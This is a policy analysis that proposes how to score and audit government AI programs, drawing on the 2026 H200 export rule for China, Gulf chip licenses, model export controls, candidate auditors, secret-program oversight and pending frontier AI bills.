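The requirements below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

| | What the exporter must certify or supply | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The number of these chips already shipped to American customers, and the chip's specifications | Supply |
| 2 | Sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users | Supply |
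| 3 | China will get no more than half as much computing power from this chip as American customers have | Supply |
| 4 | No military, military intelligence or weapons use, no blacklisted parties, and no remote access for such users | Use |
| 5 | The buyer's procedures for screening its own customers | Recipient |
| 6 | A list of remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries | Recipient |
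| 7 | A buyer that rents out computing will not pass trained models to undisclosed users, or give military users access to them | Use |
| 8 | The buyer's physical security | Recipient |
| 9 | An independent American laboratory will test the chips before export | The chip itself |

None of the nine requirements concerns what AI the buyer will train. The fourth excludes weapons and military users, and the seventh governs who may receive a model afterwards. A civilian company could meet all nine and use the chips to train a model that automates cyberattacks. The laboratory checks only that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

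Read literally, the seventh requirement would stop Chinese cloud companies from publishing models trained on these chips unless BIS agreed, because posting a model online gives it to undisclosed users. Several of these companies publish models regularly. The requirement applies only to buyers that rent out computing, so a company that kept all its chips for itself could publish freely.

The cap in the third requirement counts every sale since the chip first went on the market, so it loosens as the chip gets older. If American customers had bought two million H200s in total, exporters could send one million to China even if Americans had since moved on to newer chips.

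BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate", but sets no minimum number of checks. It expected about 100 extra applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

The licensing figures became public because the law lets leaders of certain congressional committees demand them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release on November 19. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications.

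Tencent and its subsidiaries got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. BIS defines military users separately, so a company on the Pentagon's list can still pass the fourth certification. The committee says Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales.

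The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia replies that the review took more than half a year and ended in strict conditions and limited volumes. Whether or not the review was rushed, case-by-case review depends on experienced staff, and BIS has been losing them. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story from early 2026, reports that at least 15 licensing officers have left, as well as the director in charge of semiconductor licenses.

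Very few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. The entries in the House records are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other companies expected similar batches, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite the approvals.

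The main obstacle was Chinese regulators, who wanted companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to leave room for domestic chipmakers. But the American rule still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips for a data center in a third country. Hong Kong was almost the only place that satisfied both governments, because American export law treats it as part of China and Chinese customs does not. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips.

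Approvals under the rule were about 40 times the known deliveries. Judging the rule by deliveries would credit the United States with restraint that China exercised. A fair audit would report both numbers but score the approvals, since American officials decided those.

The difference greatly affects what a buyer can train. At the speed assumed earlier for the university's supercomputer grant, which is about what an H200 achieves in practice, 10,000 chips would need nine and a half months to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, while Tencent's 150,000 approved chips would need less than three weeks.

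### Would Chinese developers have got the computing anyway?

People who defend the sales often argue that China will replace any chips it can't buy by making its own, smuggling them, or renting computing power abroad. If so, an export license adds almost no computing power beyond what China would have anyway.

China's own production of AI chips is substantial. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has roughly 80% of an H200's raw speed, so the planned output would equal about 480,000 H200s, a little over half of what BIS approved. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes Chinese-made chips as having cornered the country's market.

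To measure replacement, an auditor needs to know how many more chips China would make because of an American refusal to sell, not how many it makes in total. Huawei would presumably make the same chips whether or not Tencent could buy H200s. If Chinese factories are already running at full capacity, a refusal would add very few chips over the next year or two. Over a longer period, it could attract more investment to Chinese chipmakers. But Beijing is already protecting them by limiting imports, so American sales would do little to keep China dependent on American chips.

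Smugglers can respond faster. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. That middle estimate is only 16% of the number of H200-class chips that BIS approved.

Rented computing has probably been the best substitute, since a Chinese developer could use newer chips than the H200 without importing anything. American investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies such computing, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if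 it loses overseas access to Nvidia chips entirely. Moonshot has an interest in making the restrictions sound harmful, but its forecast suggests that it could not easily replace those chips at home.

The table uses the formula for time gained to show how much the dispute matters. It assumes that Chinese developers otherwise have computing power equal to two million H200s, which is a guess. Halving that figure would double every result.

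| Chips delivered | Share that China would have replaced anyway | Time Chinese developers gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 880,000 | None | 2.6 months |
| 880,000 | Half | 1.3 months |
| 880,000 | 90% | 8 days |
| 20,000 | None | 1.8 days |
| 20,000 | 90% | 4 hours |

The first two results are somewhat too high because the formula works best for small changes. Still, Chinese developers gaining 2.6 months a year could close a three-month gap in about 14 months if American developers didn't speed up as well.

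The record so far is consistent with buyers replacing some, but not all, of the chips that controls block. Chinese models are only about three months behind after several years of controls, so the controls have not stopped their developers. But requests for 3.4 million H200s suggest that buyers could not easily replace them. After a classified briefing in April, the chairmen of two House committees said that controls had strengthened America's advantage, but they also complained of smuggling, distillation and remote access (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Both chairmen favor tighter controls, and the evidence behind their statement is secret. On the public evidence, replacing half of the chips seems more plausible than replacing 90%, but nobody has published a good estimate.

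### Closing the rental route

The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers that rent computing to Chinese companies should make replacement harder. In the same rule, BIS began requiring a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sale. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on its own purchases.

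This rule does concern what the chips will train. BIS says it aims to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models, which is why the rule exempts recommender systems. So officials can write a rule based on the kind of AI involved, though they had not done so for the H200 ten months earlier.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) includes the unusual detail that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule has also changed the case for H200 licenses, though few people seem to have noticed. When Chinese developers could rent better chips in Malaysia, an H200 license added little to their options. If the rental route really closes, each license will have more effect on what they can do. Treasury Secretary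 Scott Bessent drew almost the opposite conclusion, saying that no further limits on older chips were needed now that the government had curtailed remote access.

The audit should therefore score export rules together, as it would score grants that a sponsor had split up, and score them again whenever one changes.

### The exporter's side of the sale

Exporting chips can speed up a rival's AI development, and the revenue can speed up the exporter's own. An audit that counted only the first effect would overstate the benefit of a restriction, because a chipmaker that loses a large market may have less to spend on its next design.

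For Nvidia in 2026, the second effect is small. At an assumed $30,000 each, the approved chips would sell for about $26 billion, roughly three weeks of the company's revenue. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October, and its operating expenses, which include research, were 8% of that. If it spent the same share of the new revenue, it would add about $2 billion to those expenses. With worldwide AI spending of $1.5 trillion a year, the formula gives a gain of six hours.

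Even six hours is probably too much. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, more than all the approved chips would sell for. A company with that much spare cash isn't holding back research for lack of Chinese customers. It also expects to keep growing without them. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the forecast for the next quarter excludes China. The argument about lost revenue would be much stronger for a chipmaker that was short of money.

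The supply of chips may matter more than the revenue. If factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips, each H200 for Tencent uses capacity that could have made a chip for an American developer. The export would then slow American developers and speed up Chinese ones, with little change in the world's total computing power. The second certification is supposed to prevent this. If it works, Chinese developers gain computing power and American developers lose none, so the total rises. A condition that protects the American lead can therefore make AI arrive faster overall, and an audit should report the effect on the lead separately from the effect on overall speed.

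The fee is also a problem because the officials who license the chips would be deciding whether the Treasury receives it. At 25%, the fee would raise about $6.6 billion on $26 billion of sales, twice what the government spends on AI research outside defense.

### Selling to the Gulf

American policy toward the Gulf states has mainly promoted exports. President Trump announced chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. The Emirati plan centers on a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts, and OpenAI is among the companies due to use it. The White House said at the time that the UAE had promised to bring its security rules closer to America's, prevent diversion of American technology, and build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

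In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It said both must meet rigorous security and reporting requirements. The detailed terms are not public. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce official, praises them in Transport Topics as stricter than the country-wide caps the Biden administration planned, but also calls them confidential, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

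The Emirati agreement clearly speeds up AI development in both countries, because the UAE gets chips and the United States gets investment in its own data centers. The investment probably benefits the American economy, as supporters say, but an auditor should add it to the acceleration score.

The American AI Exports Program applies a similar policy to many countries. Trump created it by executive order in July 2025 and put the Commerce Department in charge. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomacy. Each package must comply with existing export controls and include measures to secure the models. The order doesn't require anyone to test the models for dangerous capabilities.

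A program of this kind would be hard to score as a whole because the packages could differ so much. A developer can cut off a foreign ministry's access to a model that stays on the developer's computers, but nobody can do so if the package includes the chips and a copy of the model. The Commerce Department could offer better loan terms for packages that keep the model on the developer's computers, which would cost little and improve the score for diversion. It would also need someone outside the sales effort to judge the risks, since it both promotes and licenses these exports.

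### Scores for the H200 rule and the Emirati license

| Criterion | H200 rule | G42 license |
|---|---|---|
| Capability link | High | High if OpenAI or another frontier developer trains models on the chips, otherwise medium |
| Acceleration | High at the approved volume unless China would have replaced most of it; low or medium at the delivered volume | Low |
| Recipient and diversion | Medium if BIS enforces the clause on trained models, otherwise high | Medium |
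| Safeguard conditions | Medium | Medium at least; the terms are confidential |
| Protective benefit | Low | Low |
| Decision | Halt at the approved volume; added conditions at the delivered volume if the clause is enforced | Added conditions, or no action |

The capability link for the H200 rule rests on judgment. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and downloadable models are six to seven months behind American models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, Chinese developers will match the current American models by mid-2027, well within the working life of an H200. Specialists would very likely put the chance that some of the approved chips will help train such a model above one in ten.

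The acceleration score for the Emirati license is based on better evidence. Assuming a price of $50,000 each, the 35,000 chips would cost $1.75 billion, about a day and a half of Nvidia's data center sales. Other customers would probably have bought them, so the license mostly changes where the chips run. The location could still matter if Abu Dhabi can connect them to power sooner than an American site could.

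Protective benefit is low in both cases because the sponsors offer arguments but no evidence. For the Gulf, they argue that the region would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. That might be true, but suppliers with too few chips for their home market can't export many. A department that relies on this claim should at least identify a competing Chinese offer.

Extra license conditions would be much easier to enforce in the UAE than in China. American companies will run some of the Emirati data centers, and the UAE's government wants more licenses, so the Commerce Department could ask for notice of large training runs and for the results of dangerous-capability tests. A Chinese company might agree to the same conditions, but the department would have little chance of checking compliance because its officers rarely inspect goods in China. The only safeguard American officials can fully control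 there is the number of chips they approve for export. They could approve a small batch and measure what Chinese developers do with it before deciding on the next.

### Controls on models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department also used export controls against a domestic developer, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

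The episode shows that officials can use export law to act on a finished model within days, but the law's value as a safeguard is hard to score. A 19-day withdrawal delays customers, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally to build the next one. The government also hasn't published a test that a model must pass, so other developers can't tell what would trigger the same order. The power would count for more in an audit if the department named the capability that worried it and the evidence that resolved its concern.

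On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. These include models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims and expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable. Until it finalizes the list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

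The distinction between deploying a model abroad and offering access to it makes sense under the diversion criterion, because a developer that only sells access keeps the model. The treatment of open models is weaker, because new open-source exports would get a simplified license even though nobody can recall them. Technology that is already public is exempt, which is unavoidable. American law is looser still, since it generally exempts published software. A simplified license at least lets a Chinese official ask for test results before the model leaves the country, if the ministry decides to require them.

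## Who could do the audit, and would it change decisions?

If the Commerce Department audited its own rule on selling H200 chips to China, it would be reviewing a policy that could bring the Treasury $6.6 billion in fees. The department also promotes and licenses AI exports, runs the federal center that tests AI models, and handled the government's purchase of Intel shares. An employee who gave the chip rule a bad score would be criticizing a decision by their own boss, the secretary of commerce.

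Other parts of the government have similar conflicts. The Pentagon buys from the leading AI developers, and the Energy Department relies on them as partners. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, which uses the administration's new name for AI, describes the agency as a major federal funder of AI research and lists American leadership among its goals. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race and "We intend to win it."

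President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Clayton's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the companies set up their own body for safety and security standards. Clayton is therefore responsible both for keeping the companies ahead and for deciding how far to trust them.

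### Six possible auditors

The ratings below are judgments, and they concern audits of government programs, not of companies.

| Auditor | Independence | Skill in AI | Access to secrets | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency that runs the program | Low | Varies; high at national laboratories | Full, for its own programs | Can change or stop the program |
| A specialist testing body | Low | High | By agreement | None over other agencies |
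| An inspector general | Medium | Usually low | Broad, but some department heads can block an audit | Can recommend |
| A national audit office | High | Medium | Broad, but weaker for intelligence | Can recommend, and in the US can sue for records |
| A federally funded research center | Medium | High | Good, through its sponsor | None |
| An independent board | High on paper | Depends on its members | Whatever the law grants | Could be binding |

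The American testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has the right skills but is in poor shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April a new director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

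CAISSI is also losing some of its independence. Reuters, citing The Information, reports that three of its senior officials will answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who run the White House offices for science policy and cybersecurity. Kratsios's office helps set the research priorities that a program audit would examine. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, which may be true.

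The British AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It belongs to the department that runs Britain's AI Growth Zones, so it would have the same conflict if it audited them. Both bodies would be more useful as testers for an outside auditor.

Inspectors general work inside departments but have legal protection. They can see nearly all their department's records and can subpoena documents from private companies. They can also publish embarrassing findings, as the Commerce Department's inspector general did on the end-use checks. However, the defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing certain sensitive matters, as long as he explains the decision to Congress. Legal protection also didn't stop President Trump from dismissing about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the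 law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight who had sued.

GAO, the American national audit office, is the strongest candidate because it works for Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can start the removal process. GAO had more than 3,000 employees in 2025. Federal law lets it inspect agencies' records and sue to get them, although it cannot sue for records of foreign intelligence activities. It has already audited the arms control statements, the pathogen reviews and the export licenses. But GAO cannot stop a program, and Congress cannot simply give it that power, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, which in that case meant ordering budget cuts.

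Federally funded research centers are nonprofit organizations, such as those run by RAND and MITRE, that do long-term work for one agency and often hold security clearances. They have the engineers that GAO lacks, but the agency they would audit also pays them and renews their contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) describes a similar problem in the private sector, where AI companies either evaluate their own systems or choose who does, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund the evaluators. For a program audit, GAO could choose and pay the research center, so the agency would have no say in who checks its work.

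A good precedent for an independent board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. It cannot give orders, but the energy secretary must accept or reject each of its recommendations in writing, normally within 45 days, and publish the answer. A president can disable a board, though. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, leaving it with too few members to do most of its work.

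None of these bodies could do the whole job well. The sponsor should draft the scores, since it knows the program best. GAO could then check a sample, with CAISI or a research center running any tests. This would put the final judgment outside the executive branch without requiring GAO to hire a large engineering staff.

### How many people it would take

The arms control statements took about 250 hours each. At that rate, auditing the Genesis Mission's 278 new projects would take 69,500 hours, or about a year's work for 39 people. At $250,000 per person, that would cost nearly as much as CAISSI's entire budget for a single research call.

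Most of those projects would need far less than 250 hours. If a first look took two hours per project and a tenth of them needed the full review, the total would be about 7,600 hours, or a year's work for four people. The first look would have to be honest, and someone outside the agency would have to recheck a random share of the projects cleared at that stage, because the 1977 list of 76 supposedly harmless weapons programs also came from a first look.

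Understaffing does more damage if a program can go ahead when the review is late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem about a proposed framework for evaluating new models. Under the framework, CAISI would evaluate each model but could not block its release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A draft bill from June 2026 would have provided $300 million for three years of evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*. That is about ten times what CAISI gets now.

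### Secret programs and withheld records

The Defense Department accounts for nearly all the potential value of federal AI contracts, so an audit limited to public documents would miss most of the spending. The administration has also been secretive about work outside the department. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked to see the voluntary framework under which the government reviews advanced AI models before release. It then sued to enforce the request, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

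The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one of them is the seven-page framework itself, dated July 31. The government cited exemptions for classified information, for information that other laws protect, and for internal deliberations, and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. Protect Democracy had also asked for records showing the framework's legal authority. It is hard to see why the public should not know which law allows the testing, though there may be good reasons to hide how the government tests for cyberattack ability.

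The Pentagon isn't any more open. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a suit by a news organization that wanted to know how senior military officials use generative AI.

Even when the government releases records, they may come too late. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of information requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple one. At that pace, someone who asked for an audit on the day the president's budget came out in February would get it in late July, after congressional committees have usually drafted many of the spending bills. The law should therefore require audits to be published by a fixed date.

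Legislatures already have several ways to examine secret programs:

- The yearly bill that authorizes US intelligence agencies has a classified annex with the actual budgets. Members of Congress can read it in a secure room, and committee staff with security clearances examine it in detail.
- The Pentagon must report each year to the congressional defense committees on its special access programs, which are its most closely guarded. For a few of these, the secretary can brief only the senior member of each party on each committee.
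- GAO writes classified reports and often publishes a version without the secrets.
- Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of Parliament, replaces each deleted passage in its reports with asterisks, so readers can at least see where something is missing.

The cleared staff are the most important part. A senator who attends a one-hour briefing on an AI program without an engineer has little chance of noticing an error in the program's acceleration score. Congress would need perhaps a dozen people with both clearances and experience training AI models, but AI companies can pay such people far more.

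An audit of a secret program could keep its evidence in a closed annex and publish the rest on a public page. For the Digital Biosecurity Forge, that page could give the five scores, the decision, and the name of the official who signed it, without describing any pathogen. If even a program's existence is secret, the committees could publish totals, such as 40 programs scored, six redesigned and one halted. Outsiders could not check these totals, but they would notice if they showed no programs halted year after year.

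### What the bills in Congress would cover

Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it in December 2026, and none of them would make an agency audit its own programs. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and place every duty on companies.

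The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, each large developer would undergo a yearly independent audit and have to publish the report with sensitive parts removed, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026). PolicyRisk reports that assessment reports given to the regulator would have been exempt from information requests under that version. Its text, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, also defined catastrophic risk by the conduct of a "frontier developer", so a research grant or a tax break would not have counted. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the commerce secretary would have appointed the regulator without Senate confirmation.

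The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the checking. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the bill's sponsor, Schiff (2026), had earlier praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the resources that go into them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

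Sara Jacobs argues in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "No industry gets to police itself". The argument applies equally to a department that sells, funds or licenses AI, but the bill would put the regulator in such a department. If CAISI tried to slow a developer's progress while another office in the same department promoted that developer's exports, the secretary would have to choose between them. The administration, too, evidently accepts the case for outside checks on companies, since the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

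The bills could still help a program auditor indirectly. Test results from evaluators inside OpenAI would show whether the Ohio campus was running models with dangerous capabilities. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a narrower bill that Whitesides's office describes, would let federal evaluators ask developers for their estimates of how much work AI does without human review. Those estimates would improve the acceleration scores. But all of these bills might exclude a national laboratory that trained its own frontier model, depending on how the final texts define a developer.

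### If the state builds frontier AI itself

In the US National Project that Barnett and Scher imagine, the government would be the sponsor, developer and regulator, and could classify the whole project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, used interviews with experts to design safeguards for such a project, but she takes no position on whether it should exist. (AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks.)

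She proposes an internal audit team, in addition to normal government oversight, to examine how the project manages its risks. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Its members would not manage any of the risks they measured, so they would have less reason to report that risk management was working.

Technical staff would have to report to both teams and to the project's leaders on three occasions:

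- at regular intervals, for example every quarter;
- whenever the project scaled up its effective computing, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips, by a set amount;
- whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list.

The amount set in the second trigger affects how often a project is tested. By her account, OpenAI's policy at the time called for new tests after every doubling, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If a project scaled up by a factor of five, the first policy would require two rounds of tests, the second would require one and the third would require none. She also wants the threshold for reporting a capability to be well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders have time to think.

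For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An engineer who disagreed with the project's leaders could use a protected dissent channel, where a representative would argue the case anonymously. The channel would have to settle the dispute rather than just record it.

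A board of technical experts would oversee all this, with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse new training runs. The board is the most important part of the design, because an internal auditor whose boss has promised the president a victory over China would be under even more pressure than the Pentagon officials who wrote arms control statements. It is also the part most likely to fail, since a president could replace its members or challenge its authority in court, and Congress might exempt the project from its decisions. Nobody has tried any part of this design on an AI project.

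Her advice to keep the option of giving up the race is worth adopting at the start. Before training anything, a project could write down what evidence would persuade it that safe development was not possible in time. Its auditors could then compare the results with that document, which would be much easier than arguing for a halt from scratch once thousands of people work there.

### Do assessments change decisions?

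Research on older kinds of assessment suggests that they often change the details of a project and seldom stop one.

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor found that the requirement to write environmental impact statements brought environmental specialists into the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. These specialists had more influence when outside groups could read the statements and take the agency to court. John Ruple and Mark Capone (2016) found that, for oil and gas projects in the American West, the plans agencies approved generally did less environmental harm than the ones first proposed. Some of that improvement may not be real, because a company that expects to bargain has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

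The evidence on economic assessment is less encouraging. Since 1981, US agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of their major regulations. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, found little evidence that this analysis had substantially improved regulation, although it seemed to have made a difference in a few cases. They put some of the blame on poor analysis and more on politics and policymakers' incentives.

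Audits that end in specific recommendations seem to do better. GAO tracks its recommendations, and in recent years agencies had carried out about three quarters of them within four years. That figure overstates GAO's influence, since agencies would have made some of the changes anyway and many of the recommendations are minor. The quarter that agencies don't carry out may include the harder recommendations, such as those on export licensing.

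The reviews with the clearest effects, Stanford's ethics review and the 2017 pathogen framework, delayed funding. Both covered few projects, but researchers and agencies had to address the reviewers' objections before the work could start.

An audit of AI programs would therefore probably lead to added conditions or a redesign much more often than to a halt. That would still be useful, since most of the troubling scores in research, purchasing and subsidies led to added conditions or a redesign.

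### The best-supported design

The first arms control statements came too late to change much, so an audit needs a fixed place in the budget calendar. Agencies send their requests to the White House budget office each September, and they could attach their scores then, while officials are still deciding what to ask for. The scores would go to Congress with the president's budget in February, along with a closed annex for secret programs. Tax breaks could follow the same schedule, because the budget already includes a yearly list of them. Export rules aren't in the budget, so BIS would have to score each rule when issuing it and again every February.

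Good timing is not enough, since the later arms control statements were on time or nearly so and still had little effect. Congress could give the audit some force by withholding part of a program's money until it receives the audit and the agency's reply, as it often does to get reports from the Pentagon.

The agency should also have to respond to the findings. Federal law already gives the head of an agency 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about GAO's recommendations, and since 2019 agencies have had to list in their budget documents any recommendations still open after a year. An AI audit could use both rules without new procedures. The nuclear safety board's rule would be better for urgent findings, because the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation within 45 days.

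The third feature is publication. Taylor's findings support it, and so does the 1979 newsletter that used the arms control statements to argue against the MX missile. But publication also gives officials a reason to write as little as possible, as Defense did in the 1970s. A standard form would limit this, because a missing score is easier to notice than a vague paragraph. The public version should leave out technical findings that could speed up other developers, but it should always include the scores, the decision and the agency's reply.
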